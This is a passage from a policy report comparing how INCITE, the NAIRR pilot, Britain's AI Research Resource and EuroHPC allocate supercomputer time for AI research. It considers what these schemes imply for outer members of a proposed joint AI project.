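| AuroraGPT, a family of general science models | Argonne National Laboratory | 3,075,000 |
| Molecular model for drugs that target RNA | Sorbonne University | 1,300,000 |
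| Model for discovering materials | University of Michigan | 1,000,000 |
| Language model for veterans' health records | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | 800,000 |
| Language model for biological networks | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 750,000 |
| Model of turbulence | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 650,000 |
| Model that designs proteins from text prompts | University of Chicago | 640,000 |
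| Model of turbulence in fusion plasmas | Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory | 600,000 |
| Model for analysing images of plants | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 520,000 |
| Genome model | Argonne National Laboratory | 400,000 |

The count is slightly high because the Sorbonne and Princeton teams will spend much of their time running simulations to create training data. Without those teams, the total falls to about 7.8 million.

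AuroraGPT is the closest project on the list to a general-purpose language model. Its team plans to train models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters on general text, code and scientific data. INCITE awarded it 3 million node-hours on Aurora in 2026, a tenth of the program's total on that machine. Its allocation in the previous round was 770,000 node-hours, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility.

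The Oak Ridge biology team is adapting an open-weight model, as an outer member would probably do. The project depends on Meta having released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The team fine-tunes the model on data about how genes, proteins and other molecules interact. It then plans to improve the model's reasoning about disease with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score.

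The health-records team used an earlier INCITE allocation to train two language models from scratch, entirely on records from the Department of Veterans Affairs. The larger has 13.6 billion parameters. Both models can read only about 4,000 tokens at a time, but an average patient's history exceeds 126,000. The team now wants to train a 100-billion-parameter model that can handle these long histories, and use it to identify patients at high risk of suicide. No frontier company could easily do this, because the records are private. This supports Bas and Acelas's view that public computing is most useful for work that companies neglect.

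None of the 75 summaries describes a project mainly about AI safety, so the largest open competition for American supercomputer time did little for the field in 2026. The closest are a plan to develop methods for explaining the health model's predictions to doctors and a plan to train AuroraGPT's chat models to behave as intended. The rules would allow a safety project, since INCITE accepts computer science and AI proposals. Perhaps safety researchers don't apply because their experiments are too small or too interactive for Frontier, or perhaps they apply and lose. The awards don't show which explanation is right.

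Most of the AI hours also go to the department's own national laboratories. They lead about a third of all projects (24 of 75) but seven of the ten AI projects, and those seven have 70% of the AI hours. This need not be favouritism, since laboratory staff know the machines well and can easily get help, and AuroraGPT fits the department's own plans for AI in science. A joint project's own engineers would have the same advantages over outer members, even if the reviewers were fair.

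### What "open to the world" means in practice

Six of the 75 projects have leaders at foreign institutions, two in Australia and one each in France, the United Kingdom, Spain and Israel. Together they received about 4.2 million node-hours, or 6% of the total. The largest of these awards is the Sorbonne's 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora. Foreign scientists also work on American-led teams, including researchers from Germany, Italy, Finland, Hungary and Taiwan.

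The program is formally open to applicants from any country, but 94% of its time went to projects with American leaders. The five foreign countries that lead projects are all close partners of the United States. It is hard to tell how much of this pattern comes from the reviewers, because the published figures don't show how many foreign teams applied. Language, existing collaborations and experience with similar machines could explain much of it.

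Under INCITE's call for proposals, every institution on a winning project must sign the centre's user agreement before its researchers can log in, and a delay in signing may put the award at risk. The call does not mention screening foreign nationals, which the department handles separately under its general rules for foreign access to unclassified work at its laboratories. A foreign scientist whose proposal passes scientific review could therefore still be delayed or refused access.

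Applicants must also declare any software or data that US export law controls, and the centre then decides how to protect it. This matters in practice because the machines also run research with military uses. Purdue University, for example, leads a 2026 project to simulate airflow over an Army reference design for a hypersonic vehicle. The centres use access controls to separate users' files, but they warn in their call that they cannot guarantee zero risk.

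Users who are willing to share their results have fairly light duties. They must credit the program in their publications, send periodic reports and answer a yearly survey. INCITE does not explicitly require them to publish, although a team seeking renewal has to list its papers. A team that wants to keep its results proprietary must pay the full cost of the computing. INCITE accepts only unclassified work. A joint project could use similar terms to encourage outer members to publish safety research, but they would not suit a government that wanted the computing time for its defence or intelligence agencies.

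The greatest obstacle for a state is that INCITE awards time to research projects. The program discourages what it calls umbrella proposals, which combine several loosely related projects in one application. A government's request for a block of hours to distribute among its universities would be such a proposal. Its researchers could apply separately, but the government would have no say in which of them won and no guarantee that any would.

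### The Genesis Mission and the newer machines

INCITE's 60% applies to the machines that the department names in each year's call, and the department has been planning much larger machines for AI. In October 2025 it announced Lux and Discovery, to be built at Oak Ridge with AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and Solstice and Equinox, to be built at Argonne with Nvidia and Oracle. Solstice was to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, while Frontier, which opened in 2022, has fewer than 40,000 GPUs of an older generation.

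These deals also change who gets the computing time. Department officials said that under the AMD partnership, the companies supply the machines and much of the money, the department houses the machines, and the two sides share the computing. When the government alone pays for a machine, it can offer most of the hours to outside scientists, but companies that help pay want hours in return.

A month later, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. The order directs the department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into a platform for research on national priorities such as energy and security. In July 2026 the department posted what appear to be the mission's research awards. The *GM RFA Awards List* (2026) includes a University of Delaware project that uses AI to control the manufacture of composite materials, and a Rice University project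 that predicts how mutations change proteins. The list gives titles and institutions, but not how many computing hours the winners will get on the new machines.

The INCITE call for 2027 covers only Frontier and Aurora, so a foreign team that applied in spring 2026 could not use it to request time on any of the four new machines. The department may add them to later rounds, as it did with Aurora, or it may reserve them for Genesis projects and its industrial partners. Similarly, an outer member's fixed percentage of a named computer would lose value as soon as the host built a better one. A share of the joint project's total capacity, including machines not yet built, would be worth much more, but the core members would be less willing to grant it.

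## How the NAIRR pilot and the UK's AI Research Resource share compute

Few AI researchers could use the 400,000 GPU-hours that INCITE treats as a rough minimum on Frontier. Two newer programs allocate much smaller amounts and decide much faster. The NAIRR pilot matches American researchers with computers that agencies and companies lend to it. Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) allocates time on publicly funded supercomputers built for AI. Both programs provide evidence on how to run small allocations, and NAIRR also shows what happens when a program owns none of its machines. Neither shows how to admit other states, because both serve only domestic users.

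### How the pilot began

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 called for a task force to plan NAIRR. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required the National Science Foundation (NSF) to launch a pilot within 90 days, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. Officials, academics and companies met in early November to begin designing it, as San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024) reported, and it opened in January 2024.

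NSF could not have built a supercomputer in 90 days, so it gathered existing resources for the NAIRR pilot. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) counts 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, which contribute computing time, data, models, software and expertise instead of money. The first machines came from the Department of Energy and from university centres in Illinois, Texas and Pittsburgh. A second round added resources from companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, along with hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

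The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals emphasised safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including research on testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret, protecting them from attack and ensuring that they meet safety guarantees. Teams had six months to finish. In May 2024 the government announced the first 35 projects, 27 of them on NSF-funded machines and eight on the Department of Energy's. According to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024), some investigated the safety and security of language models, and others worked on privacy. The rest included one to map permafrost damage from satellite images and another to identify farm pests.

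INCITE's 2026 round, by contrast, has no project mainly about AI safety. The two rounds are two years apart and differ in many other ways, but the difference suggests that safety researchers will apply for public computing when a program asks for their work and offers awards small enough to suit it.

NAIRR's emphasis on safety didn't last. The second call opened the day the government announced the first winners, and it extended projects to twelve months. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists thirteen focus areas for that call, one of which covered AI safety along with reliability, security and privacy. By January 2026 there were six areas. The closest to safety combines scientific discovery with improving AI's "interpretability, security and trust" (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, 2026). Safety researchers could still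 apply, but they no longer had priority. An outer member that wants hours for safety work should therefore ask for the membership terms to specify that purpose, because a host that sets priorities call by call can change them at the next one.

### From a three-page proposal to an award

Researchers can apply to NAIRR at any time. A full proposal takes up to three pages, compared with INCITE's 15. Applicants must explain their scientific goal, show how they calculated the hours requested, list any help they need and describe the team's experience. At least two reviewers assess each proposal in a roughly monthly round. They consider how well the project fits the focus areas, whether the method is feasible, whether the team is ready and whether it needs NAIRR's resources. Dahan and colleagues warn applicants not to write the proposal like a research grant application. Reviewers mainly want to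 see that the team can start at once and has already tested similar work on a similar machine.

A matching committee next decides where each project will run. Every organisation that lends a resource has a representative on the committee, which can change the machine and the number of hours. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets no upper limit on requests. If a good project needs more than its chosen machine can spare, the pilot moves it to another available resource.

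This arrangement lets companies see what researchers are planning. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask the pilot to hide their proposals from the non-government partners. A joint AI project would need similar protection, because an outer member's application would reveal its research plans to core members who might be competitors.

The NAIRR pilot's promised waiting time has grown. Under the May 2024 call, a team that applied by the 15th would have a decision by the end of that month. The pilot later told applicants to expect one by the end of the following month. According to the January 2026 slides, a decision comes within three months, and setting up accounts takes another one to three weeks. Three months may be an outer limit that few applicants reach. Even so, a monthly review stays quick only if the program has enough reviewers and machines.

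By September 2025 the pilot had added a faster route for beginners. Its start-up awards are capped in size, and applicants get an answer within two weeks, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025). The applicant fills in an online form, attaches a page of explanation if needed, and gets up to three months on one machine to set up software and measure how much time a full project would take. The directors' awards at Oak Ridge and Argonne serve the same purpose for INCITE.

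NAIRR also gives time to teachers, which INCITE does not. In a sample application from Dahan and colleagues, a class of 150 students needs ten hours a week on a GPU for a two-week final project:

$$150 \times 2 \times 10 = 3{,}000\ \text{GPU-hours}.$$

That would take up very little of a frontier developer's cluster. For an outer member with three experienced engineers, a few such courses could be a better first use of its hours than a research project, because people who know how to use the machines would get more out of every later allocation.

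A fourth route, which the pilot calls deep partnerships, lets companies work closely with selected research teams on terms that vary by company.

Researchers must apply to NAIRR through an eligible US organisation, such as a university, non-profit, government agency, or a start-up or small business with a federal grant. They need US citizenship only for a few machines, mostly at federal sites. A Kenyan doctoral student could therefore apply from a university in Texas but not from one in Nairobi. INCITE is more open in this respect, since foreign institutions can lead its projects.

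Winners must make their research openly available. NAIRR awards no money, so they must also cover their own salaries and other costs. A group without a grant would therefore struggle to use its hours, even though NSF describes access as equitable regardless of an institution's size or funding. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* lists the reporting duties as short updates after one and six months and a three-page final report.

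### Growth and total capacity

By mid-2025, after 18 months, the NAIRR pilot had served more than 400 research teams and educators in 48 states. A year later, the total was about 900 in all 50 states, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), so the pilot was adding users at nearly twice its earlier pace. NSF gives a slightly lower figure of over 800, probably because it counts only research projects, not courses.

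Neither announcement gives a typical award size or the number of applications, so readers can't calculate an acceptance rate as they can for INCITE. The pilot's website lists winning projects with details of their allocations, but that list doesn't show how many good proposals failed or how many hours the winners first requested. Both figures would help a joint project judge whether this kind of scheme meets demand.

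The best public estimate of the total comes from *The NAIRR Pilot*, an early analysis by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It put the capacity of the pilot's machines at the equivalent of roughly 5,000 H100s. Projects could use only part of that capacity, about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours. This came to roughly $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about as much computation as DeepSeek needed to train DeepSeek-V3. The real amount was probably smaller, because CSET's capacity estimate assumed full utilisation.

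Dozens of research teams shared roughly as much compute as one Chinese company used for a single model. Petropoulos and colleagues criticise this kind of scattering.

### What borrowed machines mean for continuity

Much of the capacity in CSET's estimate is no longer available. CSET counted about 29,000 GPUs, and most of them were probably in Summit, Frontier's predecessor at Oak Ridge, which had more than 27,000. Summit is absent from the January 2026 list of resources. Dahan and colleagues count about 3,500 federally supported GPUs on that list, and some of the machines also serve other NSF users. Computing power has fallen less than the number of chips, because about 1,360 of the newer GPUs are H100s or similar, each as powerful as several of Summit's. The drop is still large for a program that was adding users every month.

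Company donations are less steady. The same slides list six commercial cloud services, three of which, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, were on pause. Dahan and colleagues don't explain the pauses, but projects had probably claimed everything these companies offered, since resources may leave the pilot at that point under the terms of the 2024 call.

In *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), the cloud company Voltage Park promises one million H100 hours. This is a generous gift to academics, but 114 chips running continuously would use it up in a year. Researchers who had built their experiments on it would then have to find another provider and perhaps adapt their software to different chips.

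The NAIRR pilot spreads its risk across more than 25 private partners and about a dozen federally funded machines, so if it loses any one of them, it can move the affected projects elsewhere. Borrowing computing capacity also let it open within about three months of the executive order, which no program that had to buy its own hardware could have done. The drawback is that NSF cannot promise anyone a particular amount of computing two years ahead.

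In September 2026 NSF announced an operations center to turn the NAIRR pilot into a permanent service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and NSF will pay them $35 million over five years. They will run a new national web portal, coordinate the organisations that lend resources, and train and support users. They will take over the pilot's work gradually, with a year to plan how they will handle allocations and two years to complete the handover.

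The $35 million pays for the operations center's administrative work. Under NSF's solicitation, the center may not use this funding to acquire or operate the computers that researchers use, or to run competitions that select and fund new resources for NAIRR. Continued payments depend on the center's performance, NAIRR's priorities and the availability of funds. In August 2026, NSF also launched a $100 million program of regional AI hubs, which should expand access to computing through partnerships with states, universities, companies and philanthropists. The operations center will coordinate with these hubs but won't control their machines.

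The center that will succeed the NAIRR pilot makes the program harder to abandon. The pilot began as a two-year initiative under President Biden, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended the center. Few programs survive such a change of government, and NAIRR now has a staff, a budget and users in every state.

A joint project that relied on companies to supply its outer members' hours would have the same problem, but more severely. An American academic who loses a donated cloud service can apply for another machine, but a state that has agreed not to build a rival model in exchange for computing time may not easily recover what it gave up. Such a state would want its hours to come from machines the project controls, or at least from donors contractually required to replace whatever they withdraw.

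### Britain's AI Research Resource

The British government has taken the more expensive approach of paying for dedicated machines. The first stage of AIRR cost £250 million and consisted of Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, with 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, and Dawn at Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel GPUs. AIRR opened in July 2025, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page. In October 2026, Zenith, a newer Cambridge machine, replaced Dawn in the scheme's entry-level route. The government plans to expand AIRR's capacity twentyfold by 2030.

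*AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the government's guidance, sets out three routes to compute time. The last column below shows how many chips a team could run day and night for the whole period of each award.

| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours | Time limit | Chips in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | About 5 |
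| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organisations developing AI products | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | About 9 |
| Innovator | Larger research teams and partnerships | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 11 to 34 |

A Gateway award spread evenly over its three months gives a researcher about five chips, hardly more than the four GPUs that a typical academic could already use according to the 2024 survey. But a large machine lets researchers use their hours in bursts, on many more chips than they have at their university. They could use half of the award on 100 chips for two days, study the results, and use the rest a month later.

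Even the largest Innovator award is small by American standards. It equals all of Isambard-AI for a little over a day, and INCITE might reject a request more than twice that size as too small. AIRR therefore comes much closer to what Bas and Acelas wanted from EuroHPC. EuroHPC's minimum request of 28,000 GPU-hours was larger than any award available through Gateway or Rapid Access. The Innovator route closed to applications in January 2026, but according to the guidance, more routes for large projects will follow.

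The Gateway process is unusually simple. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's largest public funder of research, describes it in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. One member of the AIRR team gives each application a light review, asking whether the project uses AI in a new way, what it will produce, who will benefit, and whether it supports the government's industrial strategy or other policies. The team then sorts the applications into three tiers.

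Every two weeks the team shares out whatever hours are free. Applications in the top tier come first, with priority for people who have never used AIRR. If there aren't enough hours for all of them, the team chooses partly at random. Any remaining hours go to the middle tier, also partly by lottery. Successful applicants should get access about a month after applying, and the rest have to apply again to be reconsidered.

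A lottery suits small awards, because reviewers can usually spot a weak application but have no reliable way of ranking twenty decent ones. It also saves time and makes favouritism harder. Governments might not accept it, because a minister whose country had joined a joint project for its computing time would have to explain losing a draw. The project could avoid this by guaranteeing each state a minimum and using a lottery only for the remaining hours.

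AIRR also treats fast users differently than the American centres do. Argonne can take hours away from a team that falls behind. An AIRR Gateway team that has used more than 90% of its award can ask once for another 50%, if it still has time to use the extra hours. Both rules tend to favour experienced teams, but AIRR's priority for newcomers has the opposite effect.

British subsidy law requires companies, but not universities, to fund part of each project themselves. The computing can make up at most 70% of the cost of a small firm's feasibility study or industrial research, and at most 50% for a large firm. For work closer to a finished product, the limits are 45% for small firms and 25% for large ones. Having to fund the rest discourages firms from applying for free hours they have no serious plan to use.

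All AIRR projects must take place in the UK and aim to deliver benefits there. That condition is reasonable for machines that British taxpayers bought, and it also means AIRR has to vet only organisations under British law. A joint project could not copy it, because outer members would join to do research at home and benefit their own people. But the host country would have paid for much of the hardware and would supply the electricity, so its legislature might well demand a similar rule. Members would have to settle the question in the membership terms before anyone wrote the application form.

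### The London Economics evaluation

AIRR has a published outside evaluation, which NAIRR still lacks. In February 2025 London Economics, a consultancy, won a contract worth about £265,000 to carry it out, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the official register of public contracts. The firm was to assess whether AIRR had improved access to computing and whether this had led to more science, a more skilled workforce, wider adoption of AI and safer AI.

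The government published the results in November 2026. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that London Economics considered the speed of the set-up "remarkable" for government infrastructure. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 institutions. In a survey, the vast majority of users thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths credited AIRR with new innovations, products or services.

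These are good results for a new program, especially that most users consider the application process worth the trouble, which they are the right people to judge. The two-fifths figure is much harder to interpret because it counts a start-up's finished product together with an academic's new technique and depends on users' own opinion of their work. People who hope to receive more free computing also have a reason to describe their last award as a success. Salmon doesn't report how many users answered the survey or whether they were typical of the rest.

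Timing is another problem because the evaluation contract ended in March 2026, less than nine months after AIRR fully opened. A three-month project can finish in that time, but other researchers can seldom check its findings or build on them. The word "baseline" in the study's published title suggests that the government intends to measure longer-term effects later.

The main limitation of a user survey is that it cannot show what users would have done without AIRR. Some would have rented a commercial cloud, used their university's cluster or chosen an experiment that needed less compute and taught them just as much. To judge research quality, an evaluator would need to compare AIRR projects with similar projects that did not get compute time. Independent experts could read papers from both groups without knowing which was which, and the evaluator could count citations a few years later.

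AIRR is well placed for such a study. When the Gateway team chooses at random among applications of similar quality, it creates two groups that differ mainly by chance. Comparing what the successful and unsuccessful applicants produced over the following years would give a fair estimate of what 10,000 GPU-hours contribute. The comparison would understate the effect if many unsuccessful applicants later reapplied and won, but an evaluator could correct for that by recording later awards. A joint project could plan the same test from the start, so that it could show its outer members evidence that their hours were useful and learn early if they weren't.

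The evaluation was also meant to cover safer AI, but none of the results Salmon describes are relevant to that goal. The government's companion report estimates that each pound of public spending on AI computing will return about six pounds, but this economic estimate doesn't measure effects on AI safety either.

During the period that London Economics studied, AIRR had enough capacity for everyone who qualified. By the end, the firm saw signs that capacity was starting to limit demand. It attributes this particularly to Sovereign AI, a government-backed fund that invests in start-ups and gives them computing time. Academics who had faced little competition for AIRR now had to share it with companies in which the state had a financial stake.

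It is unclear how far demand will outrun supply. Another consultancy, Technopolis, estimates that the UK now needs 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, that it will need 1.1 trillion by 2031, and that national programs meet about 15% of current demand. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because 15% of even the lower figure is about five billion GPU-hours a year, and Isambard-AI could supply at most 48 million. The 15% may be a share of users or projects rather than hours. The estimates also rely on a survey that probably overrepresented existing users of the national machines.

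Sovereign AI is the more useful warning for outer members because it doesn't depend on a forecast. The British government added a new group of users, which it cared about more, to machines that had looked large enough the year before. It did this without cutting anyone's allocation or breaking any promise to its academics. A compute-time tier that guaranteed outer members the right to apply, but no fixed share of the hours, would leave them open to the same risk.

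## How EuroHPC divides time among states, researchers and companies

States that help pay for a EuroHPC supercomputer get a fixed share of it. EuroHPC, formally the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), is therefore the closest existing case of governments pooling money for shared machines and dividing up the hours. By contrast, British academics have no fixed share of AIRR's machines, and foreign governments have no share of INCITE's. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), its Governing Board consists of the European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members. The participating states are all 27 EU countries and ten others.

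EuroHPC allocates the EU's share of the hours on each machine to researchers and companies across Europe that apply for time. The states that host the machine control the rest and usually allocate it through their own competitions.

### Who owns a machine and who gets its hours

*Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* sets ownership and funding rules for each kind of machine. EuroHPC owns the largest supercomputers outright. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running them, and the host country pays the rest, alone or with other countries in a hosting consortium. EuroHPC co-owns mid-range machines with the hosts, and the EU pays up to 35% of the cost. For machines intended mainly for industry, the EU pays up to 35% of the purchase price and a group of companies pays the rest.

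The EU's hours on a publicly funded machine depend on its payment:

$$\text{EU share of hours} = \frac{\text{EU contribution}}{\text{total cost of buying and running the machine}}$$

If a large machine cost €200 million over its lifetime and the EU paid €90 million, EuroHPC would allocate 45% of the hours and the hosts would get 55%. The regulation leaves the countries in a consortium to agree on how to split their share.

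Under the regulation, the EU keeps its original percentage for the life of the machine. If an upgrade adds capacity, the EU's extra hours are proportional to what it paid towards the upgrade. This prevents a host from expanding a machine and keeping all the new hours. It doesn't help a country whose machine falls behind because EuroHPC has built a better one elsewhere, and a fixed share of Frontier or Aurora would have the same problem.

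A country that hosts a large or mid-range machine must wait at least five years after being selected before it can compete to host one of the next generation. The rule stops one or two rich countries from hosting everything, but it also spreads EuroHPC's chips across many places. Critics of the AI Factories, such as Petropoulos and colleagues, object to this scattering.

The EU can require EuroHPC's executive director to grant direct access for emergencies and for cases the EU considers essential to its security and defence, so other users may lose some of their hours. A joint AI project would probably want a similar power. Its outer members would then need a rule for replacing any hours they lose.

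### How LUMI's countries use their half

LUMI, EuroHPC's supercomputer in Finland, has many owners. EuroHPC allocates half of the machine's time. The other half goes to a consortium of eleven countries: Finland, Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. They divide their half according to what each country paid.

LUMI has nearly 3,000 GPU nodes, each with four AMD GPUs like those in Frontier, so it can supply at most about 26 million GPU node-hours a year. EuroHPC and the consortium each get half, or about 13 million. A country that paid a tenth of the consortium's costs would therefore control 5% of the machine, or about 1.3 million node-hours a year. That is more than the average INCITE award of 930,000, and the country would receive it every year without competing for it.

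A country also decides who uses its hours. Finland's national computing centre, CSC, held its own call in early 2026 for very large Finnish projects on LUMI. It reserved the right to award more or less time than applicants requested, and it takes hours away from projects that fall behind an even pace of use. CSC also told applicants that an award is only an upper limit, because jobs wait in a queue and a project may end before it has used all its hours.

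Austria has a similar arrangement on Leonardo, a large EuroHPC machine in Italy, as a member of the consortium that built it. VSC, the Austrian scientific computing centre, has distributed part of the Austrian share in awards of 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, lasting six or twelve months. VSC considers the share comparable in power to the GPU section of its own latest machine, so Austria roughly doubled VSC's available GPU capacity without building a second supercomputer.

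EuroHPC's hosting states are thus entitled to the kind of block of computing time that INCITE discourages governments from requesting. An outer member could use such a block to support whatever its government thinks important, including small safety projects that an international panel might overlook. But it would have to pay for part of the machine, and it would need a national agency that can run a competition for the time.

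A Finnish team can apply to both CSC and EuroHPC, while a team from a country with no stake in any machine can apply only to EuroHPC.

### What countries outside the EU receive

Only EU member states can host a EuroHPC machine. Other participating states can join a hosting consortium and receive a guaranteed share of its hours, as Norway and Iceland did for LUMI. This is the best arrangement available to a non-EU state, although the computer is in another country.

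Researchers from many other countries can compete for the EU's share even if their governments did not help buy a machine. For the older supercomputers, EuroHPC JU's list of eligible countries includes the United Kingdom, Israel, Ukraine, Armenia and Tunisia, which qualify through their association with Horizon 2020, the EU's former research programme. For machines EuroHPC acquired after 2020, a country must be associated with either Horizon Europe, the successor programme, or the Digital Europe Programme. The Governing Board can also admit users from any country if it finds a good reason and doing so is consistent with the EU's interests.

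A Tunisian team can apply for free hours on LUMI under the same rules as a German one, but Tunisia has no reserved hours and might get none. EuroHPC's Board must monitor how much of the EU's share goes to users in each participating state, but the regulation sets no national quotas for that share. If the Board finds an imbalance, it can shift time between types of user or propose more training and support.

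Britain's experience is encouraging for states that worry about losing access after a political break. The UK left the EU in 2020, while EuroHPC was still building its first large machines. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, British users could still apply for machines funded through Horizon 2020, because the withdrawal agreement protected their participation in programmes from that budget period. Goodwill alone might not have preserved this access. The agreement protected only the right to apply, so British researchers still had to compete for computing time.

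### Eight ways to apply

EuroHPC offers eight access routes to the EU's share of computing time. Four are for supercomputing of all kinds, one is for AI in science, and three are for companies that use the AI Factories. By March 2026 EuroHPC had selected 19 AI Factories, and the largest should have about 25,000 advanced chips each.

| Route | Intended users | Size of award | Length | How EuroHPC chooses | Wait |
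|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Teams testing software before a larger application | 200 to 2,500 node-hours | Up to 3 months | Technical check, then order of arrival | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Development | Teams writing or improving software | 200 to 2,500 node-hours | 1 year | Technical check, then order of arrival | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Regular | Large projects in any field | Large, with a maximum for each machine | 1 year | Committee ranks proposals | 4 months |
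| Extreme Scale | Very large projects with high potential impact | The largest awards | 1 year | Peer review | 6 months |
| AI for Science | Academics, public bodies and firms in EU-funded research | A fixed amount on each machine | 6 months | Experts score proposals, then order of arrival | 1 month |
| Playground | Small firms and beginners in industry | Small | 1 to 3 months | Eligibility and technical check, then order of arrival | 2 working days |
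| Fast Lane | Small firms that already know supercomputers | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | Order of arrival | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Firms building larger AI models | Over 50,000 GPU-hours | Up to 1 year | Expert panel | About 10 days |

The sizes for Benchmark and Development come from IT4Innovations (2025), the Czech national supercomputing centre. Most of the waiting times for the first five routes come from its 2026 guide for applicants. The ten-day wait for Large Scale is a target. VSC reported that EuroHPC wanted all three company routes to give access within two to ten days, and Large Scale, which has two deadlines a month, is presumably the slowest.

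Judging by its public record, EuroHPC roughly keeps to the longer waiting times. A Regular round closed on 30 March 2026, and EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists the Board's approval of the winners on 27 July, just under four months later. The Extreme Scale round that closed in the spring took somewhat over six months, if the Board approved its winners around the time the decision appeared in mid-November.

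The company routes are generous by British standards. A firm that received the full 50,000 GPU-hours through EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* could run about 23 chips continuously for three months. Through the British Rapid Access route, which is also for small organisations, it could run about nine over the same period.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) limits how much of the EU's share these newer routes can use, with up to 30% for the three company routes and up to 25% for AI for Science. On LUMI, where the EU has half the time, the companies could get at most 15% of the machine's total time. These limits protect other scientists from a sudden rush of start-ups, a protection AIRR's academics lacked when Sovereign AI arrived.

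Time is free for small and medium-sized AI firms, public researchers and companies in certain EU-funded projects. Other firms pay market rates, as LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* explains. The 2021 regulation limits paid commercial use to 20% of the EU's time on each machine. Most users who get free time have to share their results openly, but small firms working on their own products don't, so a start-up can train a private model on a public computer at no cost.

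### Order of arrival or best score

EuroHPC chooses among good proposals in two ways. In the Regular route, a committee of scientists ranks them and recommends the best. In most of the AI routes, proposals that meet a minimum standard receive computing time on a first-come, first-served basis.

In 2024, EuroHPC ran an AI route that was the forerunner of AI for Science. Two experts scored each proposal from 0 to 5 on its excellence, its innovation and impact, and the quality of its plan, without meeting to discuss it. The rules of EuroHPC JU (2024) required at least 3 points on each criterion and 10 in total. Proposals that passed received time in order of arrival until the hours for that deadline ran out, so a proposal that passed with 10 points came ahead of one with 15 points if it arrived a day earlier.

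A team's choice of machine mattered a great deal. Stylianou's *Computational Resources for HPC/AI Projects on EuroHPC JU Systems* lists the time each machine offered at each of the six yearly deadlines and the fixed size of an award. Dividing the time offered by the award size gives the number of teams that could win.

| Machine | Node-hours offered | Node-hours per award | Full awards available |
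|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo | 545,865 | 50,000 | 10 |
| LUMI | 351,455 | 35,000 | 10 |
| MareNostrum 5 | 129,377 | 32,000 | 4 |
| MeluXina | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1 |
| Karolina | 7,500 | 7,500 | 1 |
| Vega | 7,100 | 7,100 | 1 |

On the three smallest machines, the first team to pass took everything and the second got nothing, however good its proposal was.

Allocating time in order of arrival is quick and needs few reviewers, who don't have to decide whether a model of Finnish grammar is better than a model of crop disease. A start-up with a few months of money left cannot wait half a year for a committee's decision. But the method favours teams that have a proposal ready when a round opens, and these teams are likely to have applied before. Researchers who need a ministry's approval, or who are writing their first application in a second language, will tend to apply late.

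Ranking by score gives those researchers more time to apply, because a proposal that arrives on the last day counts as much as one that arrives on the first. But it rewards a strong publication record and a well-written plan, and the months of review exclude anyone who needs results sooner. A safety researcher who wanted to test a newly released open-weight model through the Regular route would wait at least four months after the model's release for access, and possibly much longer, since the route has only two deadlines a year.

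AIRR's partial lottery avoids some of these problems. It can be nearly as fast as first-come, first-served allocation, but a team gains nothing by applying an hour before its rivals.

Because it receives so many proposals, EuroHPC gives out Benchmark hours in order of arrival within a monthly quota (EuroHPC JU, 2025). But a team that submits several proposals in the same month receives hours for its second only after other applicants have received hours for their first. Without this limit, a large laboratory could fill the queue by itself.

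Research projects that already have EU funding skip the scientific evaluation in AI for Science and get priority, as do certain winners of European Innovation Council awards in the company routes. This saves reviewers from judging the same project twice. But funded projects may take the hours before a team without a grant can get them, even if that team applied first. An outer member whose researchers rarely win grants from the core states would do badly under such a rule.

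### How many applicants win

EuroHPC's current calls list waiting times but not success rates, so, unlike with INCITE, readers can't calculate from them how competitive the routes are. The older figures are incomplete but still useful.

From 2021 to September 2023, EuroHPC received 120 applications related to AI, according to Bas and Acelas. Of these, 90 were for Benchmark or Development, the two routes with small awards. Only 13 were for the Regular route and 17 for Extreme Scale. By September 2023, five of the Regular projects and three of the Extreme Scale projects were running. Those figures give success rates of 38% and 18%, but the true rates may be higher, since EuroHPC may still have been reviewing some of the other applications.

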